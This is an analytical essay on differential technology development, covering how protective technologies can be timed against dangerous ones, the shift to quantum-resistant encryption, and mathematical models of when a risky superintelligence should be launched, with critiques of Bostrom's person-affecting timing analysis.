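Differential technology development means changing the relative timing of technologies so that protective ones arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains why only relative timing matters by imagining a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. If weapons research, defensive research, politics and people's thoughts all ran twice as fast, the same events would happen in half the time and end the same way. A policy can change the outcome only if it speeds up some things more than others.

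Governments have not usually thought about research in this way. Bostrom cites Harvey Averch's history of American science policy between 1945 and 1984, when officials mostly argued about how much to spend and whether the government should choose which technologies to back. They assumed that progress was good, though critics increasingly questioned this.

Climate policy is a partial exception, because governments deliberately promoted clean energy to replace fossil fuels. Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, use this as a model for dealing with synthetic biology and AI. "Risk-sensitive innovation" is their new name for differential technology development. When writing the earlier version, Sandbrink and colleagues also saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and principles for designing institutions. A better procedure for inspecting laboratories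 could then count as a protective technology.

They distinguish three kinds of protective technology:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from using the weapon.
- A defensive technology reduces the harm but leaves the dangerous technology as it was. A vaccine against an engineered virus does this.
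- A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants did.

Safety, substitute and defensive technologies differ in whose cooperation they need. A safety technology works only if the owners of the dangerous technology install it and use it properly. Sandberg reports that the American military resented permissive action links, lagged for years in fitting them, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A substitute has to be good enough that users want to switch. A defensive technology can protect people even from someone who refuses to cooperate, such as a terrorist who won't build a weak point into a virus, so it is usually the best hope against a deliberate attack.

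Promoting a protective technology also has an advantage over promoting a ban, because a single funder can get a useful defence built. The unilateralist's curse makes bans fragile, since a single defector can break them. Suppose ten funders consider a good project and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Sandberg therefore sees diversity among funders as a strength. But the same arithmetic applies to a harmful project that looks protective. If each of the ten has an independent 5 per cent chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 40 per cent.

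An early start helps, but Sandberg and his co-authors found that the strategy can still work late in the spread of a harmful technology. Clean energy, for example, became competitive only after the world had burned fossil fuels for two centuries. A late start seems to hurt safety technologies most, because it is much harder to add security to a finished system than to design it in.

### How one technology leads to another

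To change the order, strategists need to know how technologies depend on one another. The most rigid relationship is when one technology enables another. Nobody could make a telescope before there was clear glass, for example. Sandberg points out that people can sometimes foresee such dependencies long before anyone builds the machine. In 1714, Emanuel Swedenborg correctly observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight.

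One technology can also modify another, as radio did when it made telephones mobile, or replace it, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. It can hasten a technology that would have arrived anyway. For example, faster computers make AI easier to build. Some of this influence is social, because the first technology in a field tends to attract investment, set technical standards and shape regulations, which helps similar technologies and hinders competing ones.

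These relationships only partly determine the order. Inventors often independently create the same thing at about the same time, because the necessary parts have become available and many people want it. A funder probably can't delay such an invention much. Other technologies become possible long before anyone makes the effort to build them. Sandberg's example is the semaphore, a system for sending visual signals over long distances. He thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently enough that their order depends largely on chance, and these are the ones whose order people could most easily change.

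Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling", which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, for two technologies with a predictable timing relationship, where developing one robustly tends to lead to the other. The unwanted technology may be a necessary step on the way to the desired one, or an obvious and irresistible next step after it. His main example is brain emulation, since research towards it might produce a dangerous form of brain-like AI first. He advises considering which other technologies a desired technology is likely to bring with it before pursuing it.

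A coupling between two technologies can matter even if it is uncertain. Suppose a protective technology does 5 points of good but might lead directly to another technology that does 8 points of harm. The protective technology is worth promoting only if the chance that it leads to the harmful one is below 5 in 8, or 62.5 per cent. Someone who considers the protective technology alone will overlook the possible harm.

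The same problem arises within a single field. IFP's policy essay *Preparing for Launch* argues that the order in which AI capabilities appear may matter as much as which ones appear, and that the United States should accelerate the beneficial and defensive ones. This makes sense when defensive capabilities are separate from offensive ones. But a system that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds flaws that a criminal could exploit. Because the same ability serves both purposes, developers can't build the defensive one first and can only let defenders use it first.

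### The preferred order of arrival

Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence early depends on whether it arrives before or after advanced nanotechnology. A well-made superintelligence would reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Humanity therefore faces only one of the two risks if superintelligence comes first, but both in turn if nanotechnology does.

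Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a transition risk (a one-off chance of disaster when people introduce it) of 10 per cent, and nanotechnology one of 5 per cent. Suppose also that safe AI would completely remove the risk from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both transitions, which it does with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The total risk is then 14.5 per cent, so under these assumptions AI should come first.

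This assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which Bostrom himself doubts. If AI comes later, researchers have more time to learn how to control it. Suppose the extra time cuts its risk to 4 per cent. Developing nanotechnology first then carries a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8 per cent. This is lower than the 10 per cent risk of developing AI first, so the preferred order reverses.

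| Sequence | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI no safer | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI safer | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Both delayed, AI still first | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Developing nanotechnology before AI is better only if the delay reduces AI's risk enough. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology, a the risk from AI if it comes first, and b the risk from AI if it comes later. Nanotechnology first is better when n + (1 − n)b is less than a, so b must be below (a − n)/(1 − n). With the numbers above, the delay has to reduce AI's risk from 10 per cent to less than about 5.3 per cent. If nanotechnology were at least as dangerous as AI, no delay could make it worth putting first, because n alone would equal or exceed a. This agrees with Bostrom's view that the case for delaying superintelligence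 is most plausible if its risks are much larger than those of other disruptive technologies.

The last row of the table is the best of the four. The gain in the third row comes from the extra time, and nanotechnology's early arrival only adds to the danger. If people could hold back both technologies while they learned to control AI, they would get the gain without the extra 5 per cent. But they might not be able to, since holding back two technologies is presumably harder than holding back one.

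Nanotechnology might also change the risk from AI directly. Bostrom mentions that a lesser challenge could prepare humanity for a greater one by forcing countries to build better institutions and cooperate more, which would be a reason to let nanotechnology come first. But nanotechnology could lead to much more powerful computers, and he thinks faster hardware makes a badly controlled AI more likely. If this raised AI's risk from 10 to 12 per cent, the total risk would be 16.4 per cent if nanotechnology came first.

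The other doubtful assumption is that AI would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If it removed only half, developing AI first would give a total risk of 12.25 per cent, still below 14.5 per cent. If AI instead helped the makers of weapons more than the makers of defences, as Nielsen fears it might, and doubled nanotechnology's risk to 10 per cent, the total would be 19 per cent. The argument for AI first therefore depends less on how dangerous AI is than on what a safe AI would do afterwards, which is very hard to predict.

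Even someone who is sure of the right order may be unable to bring it about. Bostrom notes that hastening superintelligence removes other transition risks only if it changes which technology arrives first. Suppose AI is due in 20 years, nanotechnology in 40, and a research programme would bring AI forward by two years. AI would come first anyway, so the programme would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology and would leave two fewer years to prepare for AI. If AI were due in 41 years, the same programme would put it first. A strategist therefore needs to know roughly when both technologies will arrive, and an error of a few years could mean that a programme expected to help does harm.

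### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Cryptographers have faced a real case of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that others might be listening to. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates using the quantum behaviour of particles, could solve these problems quickly if anyone could build one large enough.

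Sandberg regards the response as a clear example of differential technology development. He overstates slightly when he writes that fully developed quantum computers will crack nearly all current encryption. They threaten the methods computers use to agree on keys and sign documents, but the ciphers that then scramble the data should remain safe with long enough keys. The replacements for the threatened methods run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. They are defensive technologies because they protect against quantum computers without affecting the machines themselves.

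In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements for methods that a future quantum computer could break, and to attack each other's proposals. It published the first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures. The long competition was worthwhile, because in 2022 researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived several years of review. If banks had rushed to replace their old encryption with SIKE, they would have exposed themselves to ordinary criminals before any quantum computer could break the old kind.

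An encryption standard protects people only once engineers install it in browsers, payment systems, satellites and everything else that needs it. In a draft plan of November 2024, NIST proposed to discourage the most widely used older methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. In its 2025 timetable, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also chose 2035, and asked organisations to make their most urgent changes by 2031.

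These deadlines may be too late for some secrets, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. In a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, x is the number of years information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until such a computer exists. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will be exposed while they still need protection.

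Suppose organisations finish replacing the old encryption in 2035, a quantum computer that can break it appears in 2040, and medical records must stay private for 20 years. Although the replacement is finished five years before the computer appears, a spy who has recorded everything could read any record sent with the old encryption between 2020 and 2035 before its 20 years were up. To avoid this, organisations would have had to finish by 2020. A much shorter lead can be enough for digital signatures, because nobody can use a quantum computer to forge one until the computer exists.

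Estimates of when the machine will exist remain very uncertain. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, its basic units of information, to break a standard 2,048-bit key in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. He did so with better methods, without assuming better hardware, so anyone tracking only the size of the machines would have missed the change. Experts whom Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed in 2024 on average put the chance of a capable machine within ten years at between 19 and 34 per cent, depending on how their answers are interpreted. If they are right, the machine has a substantial chance of arriving before the 2035 deadlines.

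### When the cure depends on the poison

Cryptographers could design their defence without a quantum computer because Shor had described exactly what the machine would do. Researchers in other fields may have to study the dangerous technology itself. Suppose a weapon will appear in ten years, and engineers will need to study a working example for five years to develop a defence. The world is exposed from year 10 to year 15. If a government delays the weapon by ten years, that period moves to years 20 to 25. People gain ten safer years, which may be worth a great deal, but the dangerous period still lasts five years.

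A delay shortens that period only if people can do some of the defensive work in advance. Virologists sometimes make a pathogen more transmissible to learn how to defend against it. Sandberg would rather boost research on universal vaccines, which would protect against a whole class of pathogens. If such a vaccine works, researchers can protect people from a dangerous strain without creating it first.

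Even when nobody can prepare a defence before a weapon is invented, there can still be time to develop one before the weapon spreads. In the 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before offensive capabilities became "available to many independent powers", which could be later than when the first power acquired them. If the first inventor keeps the weapon to itself for six years, and a defence takes five years to develop after the invention, the defence will be ready before the weapon spreads.

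Nielsen gives the Dutch company ASML as an example of how long such control can last. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the American government has used that near-monopoly to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to copy the machines. But these machines are enormously complicated, and a weapon that people could copy from a description would spread much faster. The plan also gives the first inventor power over everybody else.

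Sometimes there is reason to develop a dangerous technology early, in a secure laboratory, so that researchers can start work on a defence. This makes sense only if somebody else would otherwise develop the technology and there is no safer way to find the defence. Mirror life doesn't currently meet the first condition. Everyone capable of making it could still choose not to, so making a mirror bacterium to study defences would introduce a danger that might otherwise be avoided.

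Bostrom expected AI safety work to depend mostly on theory. He thought trial and error would help people build intelligent machines more than it would help them control the machines, so researchers could do much of the safety work before the machines were built. If researchers have to learn from increasingly capable systems, delaying those systems also delays part of the safety work, and a year's pause will reduce the risk by less than a year of full safety research would.

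### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Differential technology development assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Inventors have often been wrong about this. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied, "No, it will make war impossible." Maxim knew what his gun would do to soldiers, but he was wrong to expect that this would stop governments from going to war.

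Experts can also fail to see that a technology matters. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that did not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber. The censors had good reason to look for military uses, but they missed one of the most important. They might have done better by asking what another country could build if it combined the theory with its own aircraft and computers.

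A missile shield might tempt its owner to strike first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its enemy attacks with everything, 900 warheads get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the enemy's warheads, the enemy has only 100 left to fire back, and the shield stops them all. The enemy can work this out too, and has reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before it loses them.

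This was the main reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two areas, with at most 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one area. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. By the same reasoning, missiles hidden in submarines can make war less likely, because they survive a first strike and so remove the reason to attempt one. Nielsen notes that there are comparably strong cases for calling such weapons offensive or defensive, and that the answer may depend on a country's military doctrine and its relations with others.

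In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, since it could help governments enforce necessary rules. But by 2014 he had also described it as ambivalent, because the same tools that help countries cooperate and stop terrorists could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

A technology can also reduce one risk and create another. Some biologists want to give engineered organisms a different genetic code so that their genes can't pass into wild species, but Sandberg warns that people must make sure such organisms don't gain a competitive advantage in nature. Some people hope to limit climate change with geoengineering, but Nielsen cites the climate scientist Alan Robock's concern that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of humanity.

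### When prediction is easier

Sandberg thinks some prediction is still possible despite these failures. He considers it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly positive and that a new long-lived poison in the environment is roughly negative. He gives three circumstances in which people can more easily predict a technology's effects well enough to act.

One reason a risk can be foreseeable is that it comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so they could predict that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before they built one. Similarly, an experiment meant to make a pathogen more transmissible obviously carries a risk of accident and misuse.

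Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extend the trend. For example, as the cost of reading DNA falls, keeping one's genome private will become almost impossible. Sandberg also thought it was very easy to foresee that larger language models would enable new kinds of scams and disinformation. When a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can see its effects in one place before it reaches others. They watched cars in this way before introducing many of the safety features now in use.

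All these examples concern dangers that people could foresee, or harms they could observe and then reduce. They help less in deciding whether a proposed protection will work. To judge that, Sandberg borrows three conditions from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who studied when technology can solve social problems. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to measure its success by fairly uncontroversial standards, and researchers should be improving something that already exists.

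Quantum-resistant encryption meets all of these conditions. Superintelligence as a protection against nanotechnology meets hardly any, because it would have many other effects and researchers would have to create most of it from scratch. Sandberg similarly argues that general-purpose technologies have unpredictable and often mixed effects.

These conditions are not quite sufficient, as a missile shield shows. A shield acts directly on incoming missiles, engineers can count how many it stops, and they can improve existing interceptors. But it can still make war more likely, because the other side changes its behaviour. Anyone judging a protective technology therefore also has to ask how rivals will respond once they know it exists. Better encryption raises less concern on this point because it gives its owner no new reason to attack anyone, though intelligence agencies will lose some of their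 ability to read other people's messages.

Nielsen is tempted instead by a "just-in-time" approach, in which people respond only to problems that are imminent or that they can model very well. This would avoid many mistakes about distant technologies. It works best when a defence takes less time to build than the danger takes to arrive, and when people can repair any harm done in the meantime. If cryptographers had waited until a capable quantum computer was nearly ready, they could still have protected new messages, but not the ones that spies had already recorded.

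## When a risky technology should arrive

Holding back a dangerous technology gives people time to make it safe, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, including those the technology would have removed. How long they should wait depends on how quickly safety improves and how quickly the other dangers add up. Strategists can put both rates into a simple calculation, which is useful for finding out which numbers matter most even though nobody knows their true values.

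### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, while several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, there is some chance of nuclear war each year. If that chance is 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 2 per cent over a decade and 18 per cent over a century. A transition risk occurs only once, when people introduce a technology, so it doesn't grow while they wait, and it shrinks if they use the time to prepare.

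The same technology can bring both transition risk and state risk. Before the first nuclear test, physicists briefly worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which was a transition risk. The arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this distinction, taken from Bostrom, to superintelligence. McAleese treats AI as a transition risk because the arrival of superintelligence would soon either cause an existential catastrophe or give people a safe superintelligence that could prevent all later ones. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point.

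McAleese uses an estimate that puts the total existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. The case for hurrying therefore has to rest on dangers that people create, such as war and engineered viruses, which are much harder to estimate.

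### A simple timing model

Let s be the yearly state risk from everything else, and r(T) the transition risk if people introduce the technology after waiting T years. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the transition. Its chance of surviving both is:

V(T) = e^(−sT) × (1 − r(T))

Binder (2021) applied a model of this kind to AI, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions it among earlier work. Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all state risk and that every successful outcome is equally good.

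Each extra year of waiting reduces the chance of survival by a proportion s, but it also raises the chance of a safe transition, which is 1 − r. The best date comes when the proportional gain equals the proportional loss:

−r′(T) / (1 − r(T)) = s

Here r′(T) is the rate at which the transition risk is changing, which is negative while the risk falls. If the risk starts at r₀ and falls exponentially at a rate g, the left-hand side becomes gr/(1 − r). Solving for r gives r*, the transition risk worth accepting at the best date, and from that T*, the best time to wait:

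r* = s/(s + g)

T* = (1/g) × ln(r₀/r*)

The starting risk r₀ affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk r* they should finally accept. If r₀ is already below r*, they should not wait.

If a technology has a transition risk of 20 per cent today, introducing it now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival.

| Yearly state risk (s) | Rate of safety progress (g) | Best wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of survival |
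|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 23 years | 2.0% | 94% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 8 years | 0.4% | 98% |

An eight-year wait can be best for different reasons. If the state risk is 1 per cent, the world is too dangerous to wait longer, so people accept a 9 per cent chance of disaster. Eight years can also be best if safety improves at 50 per cent, because by then there is hardly any risk left to remove. So readers can't tell from a recommendation to wait eight years whether its author thinks the technology will be safe by then.

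McAleese recommends delaying AI as long as a year of safety research removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. With his figures, he puts the threshold at a state risk of about 1 per cent a year. The formula puts it higher at first. If the chance of a safe launch is 50 per cent and a year of research adds one percentage point, that is a relative increase of 2 per cent, so a delay is worthwhile while the state risk is below 2 per cent a year. The threshold is higher because a disaster during the wait would destroy a world that had only an even chance of surviving the launch. It falls towards 1 per cent as the launch becomes safer.

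The best time to wait also depends on how the pace of safety progress changes. McAleese guesses that progress will be roughly steady, so that AI risk falls from 50 per cent to nearly nothing over fifty years. If the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year, waiting the full fifty years is best and gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. But progress might start at the same pace and slow down as researchers use up the easy ideas. If AI risk instead falls exponentially at 2 per cent a year, the best wait is about 85 years and the chance of survival is only 77 per cent. The first year or two would look almost the same in both cases, so early progress is a poor basis for predicting how long the work will take.

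### Why "now or never" is the wrong comparison

With a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year and safety improving at 10 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 80 per cent if people launch now, 91 per cent if they wait ten years and 94 per cent if they wait 23. It falls to 90 per cent if they wait fifty years and 82 per cent if they wait a hundred. If they never launch and the state risk never changes, the chance of survival falls towards zero, because even a small yearly risk becomes a near-certainty over enough years. Someone who compared only launching now with never launching would therefore launch now, and miss the 14 percentage points that waiting 23 years would add to the chance of survival.

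The same comparison can also wrongly count against a technology. Suppose the state risk starts at 1 per cent a year but falls by 5 per cent annually, as people build better defences without the new technology. Humanity then has an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever if it never launches the technology. That is better than launching now, so an overall verdict would go against the technology. But launching after about 15 years is better still, with an 86 per cent chance of survival.

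Launching too early can be worse than launching too late. In the example where the best wait is 23 years, launching twenty years too early lowers the chance of survival from 94 to 85 per cent, while launching twenty years too late lowers it to 91. The early years of waiting help most because transition risk falls fastest then. Someone who thinks these numbers are roughly right but imprecise therefore has some reason to err towards waiting.

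A known deadline can matter more than the yearly rates. Suppose another technology will arrive in year 20 with a 5 per cent transition risk, which this one could neutralise. People should then launch this one just before year 20, which gives them a 93 per cent chance of survival, compared with 89 per cent if they wait until year 23. But if the other technology arrives in year 2, launching before it gives them only an 83 per cent chance. They would do better to face the 5 per cent risk and then carry on preparing.

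The right value of s also depends on whose survival matters. A government might think that war has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying its country, while humanity faces a risk of 0.2 per cent. If safety improves at 10 per cent, that government would accept a transition risk of 9 per cent, although 2 per cent would be best for humanity.

### Bostrom's models for people now alive

The simple timing model doesn't count ordinary deaths, because humanity survives them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. For them, death from age or disease is the main danger of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it.

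His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He estimates that without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97 per cent.

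The general condition allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life in each case. Launching now is then better than never launching when:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is ten times as good, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 99.7 per cent. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also shows that the threshold is 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and does not improve its quality. The 97 per cent figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption that people would live very long lives.

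This threshold helps decide whether to launch at all, but is little help in deciding when. Suppose the risk of launching is 95 per cent today but halves every year. Launching now gives people an average of 70 more years, compared with 40 if the technology is never launched. Waiting a little under five years gives them about 1,200. Launching now because the risk is below the 97 per cent threshold would therefore be a terrible mistake, even by the model's own standards.

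Bostrom's second model allows people to wait while safety improves. In the symbols used above, the best wait is:

T* = (1/g) × ln[r₀(m₀ + g)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Because m₁ is tiny, the formula is almost the same as before, except that the individual's risk of death, 2.5 per cent a year, replaces humanity's state risk. For a launch risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, and people then accept a launch risk of nearly 19 per cent. With a state risk of 0.2 per cent and almost the same rate of safety progress, the earlier model gave a wait of 23 years and a launch risk of 2 per cent. Nearly all of that difference comes from what counts as a loss in each model.

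| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

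These waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except that 31.4 years replaces a misprinted 14.3 in the original table. A commenter on the forum version noticed the misprint, and Bostrom's formula gives the higher figure.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk. But about 2.5 per cent of people in the model die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. That loss of about 1.25 points outweighs the reduction in risk, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the first year removes five points, and waiting remains worthwhile for more than nine years. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, it drops to about 1 per cent in under two years, after which waiting longer removes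 little risk.

Bostrom also tries other assumptions about what people value. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year makes a very long life worth less today, so the wait in the example with a 20 per cent risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. He then makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Adding this change makes the wait 1.1 years. In the case with a 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the wait stays between about 7 and 11 years under all these assumptions.

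Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate matters more than any of these simplifications. The rate has to be 2.5 per cent a year to produce an average of 40 remaining years, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. By his own figure, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. Far fewer people would therefore die during a wait of a few years than the model implies. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year grows from eight months to about eleven years. That is probably too long, because the people now alive would grow older during the wait and die faster, but the wait would still last years.

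Bostrom also has models in which the rate of safety progress changes once the system exists. His critics mostly dispute assumptions already present in his simpler models.

### Objections to counting only the living

Häggström, one of the harshest critics, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. If everyone dies, the model counts the years lost by people now alive but nothing for those who would have been born later. Bostrom himself notes that when he took future people into account in a 2003 paper, very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

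A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much this omission matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where Bostrom's best wait is eight months, they would now wait eleven years, so even a fairly weak concern for the future overturns the recommendation to hurry. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from nearly 19 per cent to about 6.

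Bostrom replies in the same discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying such parts separately is useful. He adds that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. A critic answers that governments can care a great deal about extinction without caring about future people as much as present ones, and cites plans for managing nuclear waste over centuries. Another commenter thinks most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cites falling birth rates.

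Both sides are partly right. People seem to care less about the distant future than about their own families, but the commenter's calculation requires only modest concern for it. It is also fair to study an ethical view without holding it. But in the paper's conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. He restates the ethical assumption in the same paragraph, but a policy-maker could easily quote the analogy without it. Häggström suspects that the restriction to living people will let Bostrom disown the recommendations while others use them.

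Consent is a separate problem. Häggström thinks that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. In real surgery the patient decides, and another commenter said that Bostrom's analysis left no place for the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the options to inform a decision without settling who should make it. That answers the charge that he wants a planner to decide for everybody, but it doesn't help people who would refuse the operation, because a launch would expose them to the risk anyway.

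People also want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as for the world to continue or for their children to be happy. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. This argument covers only living relatives, and Häggström says his own concern for future generations falls outside it.

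The best launch date differs even among people now alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by the formula someone with ten years left should prefer to launch at once, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch than his main results suggest.

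This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Suppose only one person in ten received a 1,400-year life and everyone else went on as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves such questions out of the paper. A forum commenter worries about a worse outcome, that the owners of an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model cannot represent outcomes like this, because any that are worse than death would need a negative value in the calculation.

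Other critics find the 1,400 years arbitrary. In the timing model, the exact figure matters little as long as it is large. In the 20 per cent case, the wait would shrink from eight months to five if a successful launch made people live for ever. It would be two and a half years if they lived for 200 years, and about eleven years if they lived for 60. The recommendation to hurry therefore depends on lives becoming several times as long as they are now, but not on extreme life extension.

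It also depends on superintelligence being the main way to get those lives. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best wait in the same case would rise from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom similarly says that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, they might reasonably wait fifty years for a much safer launch. One commenter complains that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good reason to wait longer, but he notes that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone uses cryonics.

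### When the danger comes from growth

Economists have studied a related choice in which a technology makes people richer but might kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The danger in Jones's model is a state risk, which lasts until people switch the AI off, whereas in Binder's model people face the danger once, at launch.

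In a simplified calculation, whether to keep running a risky AI depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with staying alive. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Running the AI for another year gains a tenth of a year's consumption and loses a hundredth of the value of a year of life, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, so it is worth running for now. As people get richer, another 10 per cent matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

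How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, as economists often assume, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, and people end up consuming 55 times as much, at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling instead adds half as much well-being as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of about 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which assumption is more accurate, and the acceptable risk is about eight times higher under the first than under the second.

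Jones also finds that the planner will accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra consumption soon matters less to a rich person, but an extra year of life remains valuable, especially if there is plenty to enjoy in it. Bostrom's results favour such high risks for the same reason. A reader who expects superintelligence to bring mainly wealth should therefore accept far less risk than one who expects it to cure ageing.

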